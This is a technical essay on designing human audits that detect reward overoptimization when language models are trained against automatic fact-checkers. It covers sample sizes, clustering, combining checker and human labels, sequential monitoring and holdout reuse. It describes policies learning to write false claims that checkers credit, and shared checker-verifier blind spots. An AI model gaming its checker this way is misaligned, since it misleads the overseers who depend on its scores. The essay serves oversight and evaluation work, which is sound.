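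A two-sided 5% test reports a change only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to catch a true change D 80% of the time, D must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting D = 2.80·√(2q/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 · 2q / D².

With q = 0.20, detecting a five-point change (D = 0.05) takes about 1,250 claims per checkpoint, and detecting a ten-point change takes about 314. The value 0.20 is an assumption and may be a little low, since SAFE's labels differed from those of Min and colleagues' annotators on 28% of claims, and people disagreed with OpenAI's grader on 25%.

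If the disagreement rate changes during training, the sum of the rates at the two checkpoints replaces 2q. In the example that introduced the score identity, the false-credit rate rises from 20% to 50% while accuracy stays at 60%. Disagreement rises from 14% to 26%, and the gap grows from 2 to 14 points. Detecting that 12-point change in the gap would take about 220 claims per checkpoint.

The choice of D should depend on the policy's accuracy, p. If only the false-credit rate b changes, the gap changes by (1 − p) times as much. A five-point increase in the gap therefore means that b has risen by 12.5 points at 60% accuracy, but by 50 points at 90%. If the checker credits 90% of true claims and b starts at 20%, detecting a 12.5-point rise in b takes about 1,030 claims at 60% accuracy and about 11,700 at 90%, because fewer claims are false at the higher accuracy.

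### From claims to answers

Claims in the same answer tend to be alike. If a policy invents a career for an obscure person, the checker may wrongly credit five claims about that career together, and these tell auditors less than five claims from different answers. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this likeness on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m claims per answer, the required number of claims grows by the *design effect*,

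design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

With 25 claims per answer and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 3.4. The audit then needs about 4,270 claims, or 171 answers, per checkpoint to detect a five-point change, and 43 answers to detect a ten-point change. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, these audits cost roughly $680 and $170 per checkpoint. If auditors instead spend three minutes on each claim at $20 an hour, an answer costs $25 and the larger audit about $4,300.

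These results depend heavily on the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the answers needed per checkpoint.

| Assumptions | D = 0.05 | D = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.20, ρ = 0.1, 80% power | 171 | 43 |
| q = 0.10 | 86 | 22 |
| q = 0.30 | 256 | 64 |
| ρ = 0 | 51 | 13 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 412 | 103 |
| 90% power | 229 | 58 |

The least certain input is ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions, on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which puts each math problem in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. If the groups were of equal size, those ratios would imply intraclass correlations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.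 These correlations are between a model's scores on related questions, not between disagreements of a checker and an auditor, but they suggest that 0.1 is at the low end for ρ.

An analyst who forgot to account for the clustering in the main design would report a standard error 46% too small. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper handles related items by resampling whole questions when computing the uncertainty. The equivalent for an audit is to resample whole answers.

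A pilot can replace the guesses about q and ρ. The team computes the gap for each of perhaps 30 answers and takes the variance V of the gaps. The number of answers needed is then 7.84·2V/D². The main design implies a V of 0.027, so the gaps of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that spread, FactTune's 25 answers per model could reliably detect only a change of at least 13 points, which is larger than the ten-point difference in its medical results.

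Auditors don't have to check every claim in an answer. If they check ten random claims per answer instead of 25, the design effect falls to 1.9. They then need 239 answers per checkpoint but only 2,390 claims, 44% fewer than before. The cost falls by less than 44%, because auditors have to read more answers for context. Checking only a few claims per answer is also a poor way to notice padding or omissions.

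### Using the same prompts at both checkpoints

If the later checkpoint gets harder prompts, such as more questions about obscure people, its gap may grow for that reason alone. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts removes much of this noise. The team can't match individual claims because the two answers to a prompt differ. Instead, it computes the gap for each answer, subtracts the baseline's gap from the later checkpoint's, and averages these differences over prompts. If the two gaps have equal variances and correlation c, pairing multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 − c. At c = 0.3, the number falls from 171 to 120.

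Miller's example of the benefit of pairing contains an error. Two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, so detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. By his own formula, pairing halves the variance to 1/12, and about 727 questions are enough.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this effect on human ratings of machine translations. Using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on which of six datasets was used. If the two systems' ratings have equal variances, these increases correspond to correlations of 0.14 and 0.64, which would reduce the 171 answers to 147 and 62 respectively. The correlation between two checkpoints of one policy is unknown. The checkpoints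 share most of their knowledge, but heavy training can change which prompts the checker gets wrong.

Doubling the number of prompts is a better use of auditors' time than sampling a second answer to each. Both double the labelling, but in another of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half.

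Standard software can do much of this planning. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates the number of items needed for a given power and can simulate two models that share item difficulty. Its basic formula compares two proportions, so a team using it for claims would still need to adjust for the design effect.

### Combining human labels with checker scores

A team can run a checker on thousands of answers and pay people to label a hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. For an audit, the method estimates true accuracy as

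mean checker verdict on many claims + mean of (human − checker) on a few claims.

The first term is precise but biased, and the second corrects the bias by estimating it from a random sample. If the checker accepts 74% of the claims in 2,000 answers, and human verdicts on 100 other answers average 14 points below the checker's on the same answers, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

With N claims in the large set and n labelled claims, all independent,

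variance = Var(checker)/N + Var(human − checker)/n.

When N is large, the first part is close to zero and the second is about q/n. Human labels alone have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the combination has lower variance when q is below roughly p(1 − p). That limit is 24% disagreement for a policy with 60% accuracy but only 9% for one with 90% accuracy, because when most responses get the same human label, there is little variance for the checker to remove.

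In the running example, overoptimization eliminates this saving. Assume 100 audited answers of 25 claims each and the same design effect as before. At the baseline, where disagreement is 14%, the combined estimate of accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for human labels alone. At the later checkpoint, disagreement has reached 26%, and the combined estimate is no more precise than human labels alone.

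*PPI++* (2023) avoids wasting labels on a bad checker by multiplying its verdicts by a weight in both terms. A weight of one gives the original method, a weight of zero ignores the checker, and the data determine the best value. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the sample size. When N is much larger than n, the best weight reduces the labels needed by a fraction R², the squared correlation between checker and human verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, their formulas imply

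R² = p(1 − p)·(a − b)² / [s(1 − s)],

where s is the checker score and a and b are again the shares of true and false claims that it credits. In the example, R² is 0.50 at the baseline and 0.20 later, so the checker saves half the labels at first and a fifth after training.

The same reduction applies to the gap between the checker's average score and accuracy. Once the checker has scored thousands of answers, its average is known almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the accuracy estimate.

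A biased checker doesn't bias an estimate that combines its scores with human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested this with translation data. They treated the human ratings of a whole dataset as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples in which 20 to 200 translations had human ratings and another 800 had only automatic scores. The 95% confidence intervals computed from one automatic metric, GEMBA, contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. The intervals that combined human ratings with automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

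A team can therefore use a held-out verifier in the formula instead of the training checker. If the verifier shares the checker's weaknesses, it saves fewer labels but does not hide the loss of accuracy, as long as the audited answers are a random sample from the current checkpoint.

When an audit compares two checkpoints on the same prompts, the saving in human labels depends on how well changes in the checker's verdicts track changes in the auditors' verdicts. Overoptimization weakens that relationship, so a team that plans its audit from the correlation at the baseline will probably label too few answers.

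Small audits are also less reliable because the team has to estimate the weight and the variance from the same few labels. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's simulations with small labelled samples, the standard test had a false positive rate above its nominal 5%. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference to see how large an average difference can arise by chance. This test is somewhat less sensitive and assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their mean.

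### Correcting with error rates from an old checkpoint

The score identity solved for accuracy, p = (s − b)/(a − b), is a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. If people label m₁ true and m₀ false claims to estimate a and b, and the claims are independent,

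variance = [ s(1 − s)/N + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a − b)².

A weak checker requires more human labels for the same precision because the denominator, a − b, is smaller. With 100 labels of each kind and a very large N, the running example has a standard error of 3.4 points at the baseline, where a − b is 0.70. The standard error is 6.7 points with fresh labels at the later checkpoint, where a − b has fallen to 0.40. Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between true and false cases according to the judge's error rates.

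Even so, the correction often performs worse than simpler methods. Their formulas imply that a judge with equal accuracy on correct and incorrect answers must get about 85% of each right before the correction can outperform using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes reached that threshold, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

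This method has the advantage of reusing old labels. Lee and colleagues show by simulation that the estimate stays unbiased when the calibration answers differ in accuracy from the new ones, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased if its labels come from such a set. Their guarantee requires a and b to stay the same. They acknowledge that a and b may change if an answer's length or style affects the judge, and training changes both length and style.

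In the running example, the baseline's error rates turn a true accuracy of 60% into 77%. If those rates came from 100 true and 100 false claims, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 84%, because it covers only sampling error and makes no allowance for the change in b. If b has risen by an unnoticed amount δ, the corrected accuracy is too high by

(1 − p)·δ / (a − b),

with a and b measured at the baseline. Here that is 17 points, five more than the change in the gap itself. More old labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

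In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that judges' error rates differed greatly even between two ordinary models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, a − b was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's for the judge Mistral Large, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the judge Gemma 4 31B. In mathematics, the differences were small enough to be chance. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference in error rates, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw scores.

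*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing the old calibration on fresh human labels for each new policy. If the corrected scores are too high or too low on average, the team recalibrates or declines to report an accuracy. Passing this test means little if the sample is small. With 30 fresh answers and the spread assumed above, the test would miss a five-point shift about 60% of the time, even if the baseline figure were exact.

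*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from hundreds of cases in which a judge was used in a new subject area. Its test for rejecting an old calibration was valid but had too little statistical power at the available audit sizes. Sixteen labels from the new area were more useful for readjusting the judge's confidence than for deciding whether it needed readjusting. A team with fresh labels from a later checkpoint should use them to estimate that checkpoint's accuracy.

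### Choosing which answers to audit

These formulas assume that auditors see a random sample of prompts and answers. A team can sample non-randomly to learn more about particular failures, but it then has to record how it chose the answers.

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, such as high and low checker scores, and draws a set number from each. To estimate the overall average, the analyst weights each group by its share of all answers. Suppose 80% of answers score high and have an average gap of 6 points, while the other 20% have an average gap of zero. The overall gap is 4.8 points, but an analyst who sampled equal numbers from both groups and forgot the weights would get 3 points. Even with the correct weights, if individual gaps vary equally within each group and the group averages are close, sampling equal numbers gives an estimate with a variance 36% higher than a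 random sample of the same size would.

Stratification is more useful for testing whether a checker score means the same thing for two models. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much a model depends on any single training example. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with and without the noise and had both versions write encyclopedia articles about AI. For the human check, they chose 15 topics on which both versions had a FActScore of at least 50% and 15 on which both scored below 50%.

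On the low-scoring topics, annotators gave the two versions nearly the same average for truth, 0.18 without noise and 0.17 with it. On the high-scoring topics, the average fell from 0.51 without noise to 0.43 with it, and the share of claims supported by the source text fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Human readers therefore found differences in quality between articles that had passed the same checker threshold. Ramesh and colleagues also found only weak to moderate agreement between the checker and the annotators on whether claims were supported.

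With only 15 topics per group, 25 claims per article and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the eight-point difference in truth is slightly more than one standard error, while the 22-point difference in support is more than three. The selection also left out topics on which one version scored above 50% and the other below, so the results can't be reweighted to give an overall average.

The most useful claims to check for overoptimization are those the checker began to credit during training. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify these exactly because each rubric criterion stays the same across checkpoints. With a claim checker, a team can instead select credited claims in the later checkpoint's answer that have no counterpart in the baseline's answer to the same prompt.

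In the running example, 13% of credited claims are false at the baseline and 27% at the later checkpoint. If half of the later credited claims are new and the others are still 13% false, 41% of the new ones must be false. Detecting that difference would take about 35 baseline claims and 35 new ones, compared with 220 per checkpoint for the ordinary audit. Taking each claim from a different answer also avoids most of the clustering. This audit can show that new credited claims are false more often than baseline ones, but it can't measure the overall gap, because auditors never see the claims that the checker rejected. The share of credited claims that are false can also rise because the policy has become less accurate, even if the checker's error rates haven't changed.

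*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's ratings correlate with human ratings. It uses other language models to help choose answers.

1. The judge and several other models rate every answer.
2. The program calculates the average correlation between the judge's ratings and those of the other models.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
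4. It keeps the subset whose correlation between judge and models is closest to the figure for all answers.
5. People label that subset, and the team calculates the judge's correlation with them.

On 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 labels each, the method reduced average error by 18.7% compared with random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. But it was closer to the truth than random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

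Unell and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as accuracy. A checker can count far too many false claims as true and still rank answers much as people do. The method also depends on the other models disagreeing with the judge in much the same way people do. If a policy has learned to write false claims that all the models accept, their ratings won't help find the answers that contain them. An audit for overoptimization therefore still needs a random sample, with any targeted sample labelled separately.

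### Rare failures

An audit that measures the average gap well can still miss a failure that occurs in one answer out of a hundred, such as an invented drug dose. If a failure occurs in a share r of answers, n independent answers all lack it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / r,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure present in 1% of answers needs about 300 of them, or $1,200 of labelling at $4 each. The 171 answers in the main design would include such a failure 82% of the time, and 43 answers would include one only 35% of the time.

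If auditors find no failures in 300 answers, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the auditors overlook 30% of failures, the team needs about 430 answers with none found to reach the same conclusion.

Finding one example of a failure takes far fewer answers than measuring whether that failure has become more common. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power, auditors would need about 2,300 answers from each checkpoint. Sampling the kinds of prompts where failures are likely helps more than a larger budget. If all the failures occur in drug questions, which make up 5% of prompts, then a 1% failure rate overall means a 20% failure rate on drug questions, and 15 answers to those questions should be enough to find a failure.

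## How often to audit during training

A team has to audit several checkpoints to learn when a gap opened, not just whether one exists at the end. On a fixed budget, more audits mean fewer answers in each. Suppose a team can pay to audit 400 answers, about $1,600 at Min and colleagues' price, over a run of 900 training steps. It could audit 40 answers before training and another 40 after every 100 steps, or 100 before training and another 100 after every 300 steps. As in the main design for sample size, each answer has 25 claims, the checker and auditors disagree on 20% of claims, and the correlation within an answer is 0.1.

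### Ten small audits or four larger ones

The team compares the gap in each later audit with the gap in the first. With n answers per audit, the difference has a standard error of √(2 · 0.027/n), which is 3.7 points for 40 answers and 2.3 points for 100. For one planned comparison, the smallest change the team would detect 80% of the time is 2.80 standard errors, or about 10 points with 40 answers and 6.5 points with 100.

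But the first schedule involves nine comparisons and the second three, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If the team uses a 5% test every time, a healthy run has about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm with nine comparisons and 13% with three. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. An alarm then requires a difference of 2.77 standard errors for nine comparisons or 2.39 for three, up from 1.96, and the smallest detectable changes grow to about 13 and 7.5 points.

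The table uses the corrected tests to compare how soon each schedule would reveal three kinds of divergence.

| | Ten audits of 40 | Four audits of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap jumps 15 points: average wait for the next audit | 50 steps | 150 steps |
| Gap jumps 15 points: chance of detection at that audit | 90% | over 99% |
| Gap jumps 8 points: chance of detection within 300 steps | 49% | 85% |
| Gap grows 1.5 points per 100 steps: chance of detection by step 600 | 48% | 93% |

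Frequent small audits are better than infrequent large ones only for detecting large, sudden changes. Detecting overoptimization late may also reduce accuracy only slightly. On the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning, a policy trained to twice the KL divergence at which its gain peaks keeps 92% of that peak gain.

The first audit should get more than an equal share of the budget because every comparison uses it. With 100 answers in the first audit and 33 in each of the nine later ones, the smallest detectable change is about 12 points, compared with about 13 under an equal split.

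The closest published test of audit frequency is a simulation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) modelled a computing platform that stops a training run when its evaluation score drops at two consecutive checks. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the rest it kept improving. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because it left hardly any room for two declines after the peak.

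These results favor frequent checks partly because the simulation kept the noise in each audit the same however often the platform checked. On a fixed labelling budget, doubling the number of audits makes each one about 1.4 times as noisy. Zhang and colleagues varied the noise separately. As its standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of stopped runs that were actually declining fell from 100% to 81%, and the share of declining runs that the rule caught fell from 100% to 70%.

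The two-drop rule also gave fewer false alarms because scores in healthy runs kept rising. If accuracy levelled off instead, noise alone would produce two consecutive drops 77% of the time in a series of ten equal-sized audits and 29% of the time in a series of four. A team using human audits should therefore require a drop larger than sampling error can explain.

### Combining audits to find slow drift

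The ten-audit schedule detects slow drift poorly because each comparison uses only 80 of the 400 answers. Pooling audits helps by including more answers in each comparison. If the gap grows steadily, comparing the last three audits with the first three can detect a total rise of about 7.7 points over the run.

Fitting a straight line through all ten audits does slightly better. If x is the time of each audit, in hundreds of steps, the fitted slope has a standard error of

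√(0.027/n) / √Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average audit time. For ten audits of 40, one test of the slope at the end of training detects a total rise of about 7.2 points. For four audits of 100, the figure is 6.2. The smaller audits therefore lose little sensitivity to steady drift if the team analyzes them together.

Fitting a line to the audit results also helps during training. With the drift in the table, the step-600 audit alone has a 37% chance of detecting the change, while a line fitted to the seven audits up to that point has a 61% chance, with the same correction for nine tests.

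But a fitted line is slow to reflect a sudden change. If the gap jumps just before the last of ten audits, the line shows only about half the jump. A team that thinks either pattern is possible can run both tests, as long as it includes both in the correction.

### Looking after every answer

The Bonferroni correction works when the team knows in advance how many times it will test. Many monitoring systems instead test after every new observation. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a product whose answers a language-model judge scores continuously. To detect changes in the judge, the system also had it rescore one item from a fixed set of 200 human-labeled items for every five product answers. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after each rescoring, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous monitoring.

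That test is an *e-process*, which works like a series of bets. To apply it to an audit, imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the average gap is at most 5 points. If the next audited answer has a gap of g, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ·(g − 0.05).

The bettor must choose λ before seeing the answer and keep it small enough that wealth cannot go negative. With λ = 0.9, an answer with a 25-point gap increases wealth by 18%, and an answer with a gap of −5 points reduces it by 9%. If the average gap is 5 points or less, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of wealth reaching $20 at any point is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the wealth after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, while keeping the false-alarm risk for the whole run at or below 5%. At the later checkpoint in the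 running example, where the gap is 14 points, wealth would typically reach $20 after about 45 answers.

A *confidence sequence* uses the same idea to estimate an average. A separate bettor bets against each possible value, and the interval contains every value whose bettor has not reached $20. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average, so the team can stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces confidence sequences to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai, and credits the betting approach to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

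*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAELI, a method that combines a confidence sequence with a rule for choosing which items people label.

1. Several cheap language-model judges score every item.
2. People label a random sample until at least 30 labels are available.
3. From the labels so far, the program learns to predict how uncertain the human label is for each new item, given the judges' scores.
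4. It sends items to people with a probability proportional to that uncertainty. A minimum probability gives every item some chance of selection.
5. It weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability, so a label that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. It also uses the judges' scores on all items to reduce the noise, much as prediction-powered inference does.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the same answer as the human voter in an estimated 62% of Chatbot Arena votes. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide for this rate. The best rival, RASI, which mixes uncertainty-based and random selection, needed about 1,100.

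Most of AAELI's advantage seems to come from how it combines labels and scores. In a simulation with random selection, its statistical method needed 36% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference to reach an interval width of 0.07. Choosing items by predicted uncertainty saved only another 10% at a width of 0.06. Sending people the items on which the judges disagreed worked much worse than choosing items at random.

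A confidence sequence that allows stopping at any time is also wider than an interval computed once at the end. After 10,000 simulated items with a 20% labelling rate, AAELI's confidence sequence was about 0.054 wide, compared with 0.034 for the single interval. Matching that width would take roughly 2.5 times as many labels. For a planned set of four audits, a Bonferroni correction is probably the simpler choice.

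AAELI requires every item to come from the same fixed distribution. A team can meet that condition by freezing one checkpoint and using whole answers as the items, with the share of true claims as the label. The team cannot continue the same confidence sequence as the policy trains. If accuracy is 70% for the first 200 answers and 60% for the next 200, the estimate will be near 65%, which is wrong for both checkpoints. The selection rule can also become outdated, because its estimates of which answers are uncertain are based on an earlier policy. Gao, Hu and colleagues leave changing distributions and errors in human labels to future work.

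### Detecting a change across checkpoints

An e-process can run across checkpoints, but it reacts slowly after a long healthy period. If the gap is 2 points at first, a bettor who starts with $1 and bets that the gap exceeds 5 points loses steadily, and has about a tenth of a cent left after 200 answers. If the gap then jumps to 14 points, the bettor needs about 150 more answers to reach $20, instead of the 45 needed when starting from $1.

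Change-detection methods avoid this by giving later evidence a fresh start. The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". In its betting form, if L is the factor by which the newest answer changes wealth,

new wealth = L · max(old wealth, 1).

Whenever wealth falls below one dollar, the bettor starts the next bet with one dollar. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds a new bettor with one dollar at every step and sums the bettors' wealth. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalizes both methods to observations that may be dependent and whose distribution is unknown.

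Giving each new bettor fresh money weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With the alarm set at $1,000, a healthy policy will go at least 1,000 audited answers on average before a false alarm, but a run with 400 audited answers could still have one. To limit the risk of a false alarm over the entire run to 5%, a team can divide a single dollar among the bettors and keep the alarm at $20. Shin and colleagues note that detection then generally takes longer the later the change occurs.

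In the ten-audit schedule, one bettor could start at each of the nine later audits with a ninth of a dollar. If the gap jumps to 14 points just before one of these audits, the bettor who starts there has to multiply that stake by 180, which takes about 80 answers, or two audits. The team does not know in advance how large a jump will be, but *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes averaging several detectors, each tuned to a different size of change.

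Automatic verdicts can also make sparse human labels more informative here. In one demonstration, *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combined a few scattered labels with model predictions and accurately located a drop in a deployed model's quality. The same method found no change when it used the labels alone.

An alarm can come from a change in either the policy or the checker. Li's fixed set of labelled items can separate the two, because only a change in the checker can alter the scores on those items, but the check has to be fast enough. When the system had 50 items and rescored one for every 20 product answers, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated checker changes to the product. With 200 items and a rescoring for every five answers, it made no such mistake in 60 runs. A team training against a commercial model should therefore rerun its labelled items before attributing a wider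 gap to the policy.

Li also found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild decline in only one of them, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it. Splitting 40 audited answers among six topics leaves about seven per topic, so human auditors can monitor topics separately only if they pool several audits or concentrate on a few high-risk topics.

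### What should trigger an extra audit

Held-out judges can grade a policy every 20 or 25 steps, as in the two Scale AI studies, and a program can count words and claims just as often. A team can reserve part of its human audit budget for when one of these measurements changes. An unnecessary audit costs far less than stopping a healthy run, so an audit can have a lower threshold than an alarm.

A sudden jump in the checker score is one reason to audit, since people need to determine whether the policy has learned something useful or discovered a type of false claim that the checker accepts. Auditors should label new answers, because the ones that produced the jump are likely to contain more credits given by luck than usual. Accuracy can also fall without changing the score. In the running example, the score stays at 62% if accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while the false-credit rate rises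 from 20% to 34%.

A growing difference between the checker and a held-out verifier is a more informative trigger for an audit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, this trigger would have led to an audit before training ended. It can also lead to unnecessary audits when the model is really improving, and it misses false claims that both the checker and the verifier accept.

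Auditing whenever answer length or claim count changes would have exposed Roit and colleagues' small summarizer and Yang and colleagues' science policy. The shorter biographies under Binary RAR would also have prompted an audit, which would have been worth doing even though the results would probably have been favorable. This trigger would miss a policy that replaces true claims with false ones of the same length.

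Automatic triggers may be unreliable when they depend on the easiest signals to collect. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stopped training when the training loss levelled off. It caught only 38% of the declining runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off in both.

Li tested rules for deciding when to consult an expensive judge about a decline that the cheap judge could not detect. One rule based on the cheap judge's scores worked only by checking so many answers that it cost almost 90% as much as checking everything. Another rule kept a minimum checking rate when nothing seemed wrong and checked more answers as evidence from the e-process accumulated. It cost about a third as much, but for the faintest declines it did no better than a constant rate with the same budget.

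Human audits need a similar minimum. A team with 400 answers to label could label 100 before training, 100 midway and 100 from the checkpoint it plans to release, and keep the last 100 for an extra audit if a trigger fires. If none fires, it can add them to the release audit. The release audit should go ahead even if every automatic measurement looks normal, since the most worrying errors are those that the checker and the verifiers share.

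### How a held-out audit stops being held out

An audit stops being held out when the team uses its results to choose a checkpoint, change the weight of a reward term or rewrite a prompt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning, where researchers test many models on one held-out dataset and let each result guide the next choice. The paper counts using the data to decide when to stop as part of this problem, and deciding when to stop is one of the main purposes of auditing during training.

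The best of several audit results tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the team audits a separate sample of 40 answers from each. The best result will average about 64.4%. If the team instead audits four of them, with 100 answers each, the best result will average about 61.9%.

Reusing the prompts creates a different bias, which larger audits do not remove. If auditors find many false claims about minor politicians, the team may add training questions about those politicians or adjust the checker to catch such claims. The next audit on the same prompts will then look better even if the policy makes as many errors about minor athletes as before. New human labels do not solve this, because the team has already tuned its training to those prompts.

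Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets researchers safely reuse a held-out dataset. A researcher submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The number of quantities it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

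Thresholdout suits cases in which data are scarce and each new test needs no new labels, but in an audit people have to label each checkpoint's new answers anyway. Prompts cost little compared with labeling, so the simplest remedy is to draw fresh ones from the same large pool for every audit.

Using fresh prompts loses the benefit of pairing. The team could keep it by having the first checkpoint answer the new prompts too, but people would then have to label both sets of answers. Pairing this way saves labels only if the correlation between the two checkpoints' gaps is above 0.5.

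The team can also limit what it learns from each audit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a system that gives only yes-or-no answers. Short reports help because, as Dwork and colleagues explain, earlier reports that could have taken only T different forms multiply the risk of a false conclusion from the same data by at most T. Nine pass-or-fail results have 512 possible combinations, but only ten if the first failure ends the run. A report that gives accuracy by topic and lists every false claim can take far more forms.

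Developers need audit reports to repair a checker, so a team has reason to keep two kinds of audit. Developers can freely read and use everything from the audits during training. For the final audit, someone outside the training team should draw new prompts after the developers have chosen a checkpoint, and keep them sealed until the policy has answered them. With 100 answers and an accuracy near 60%, the result has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the team resumes training because of the result, those prompts are no longer held out, and the next candidate needs a new set.
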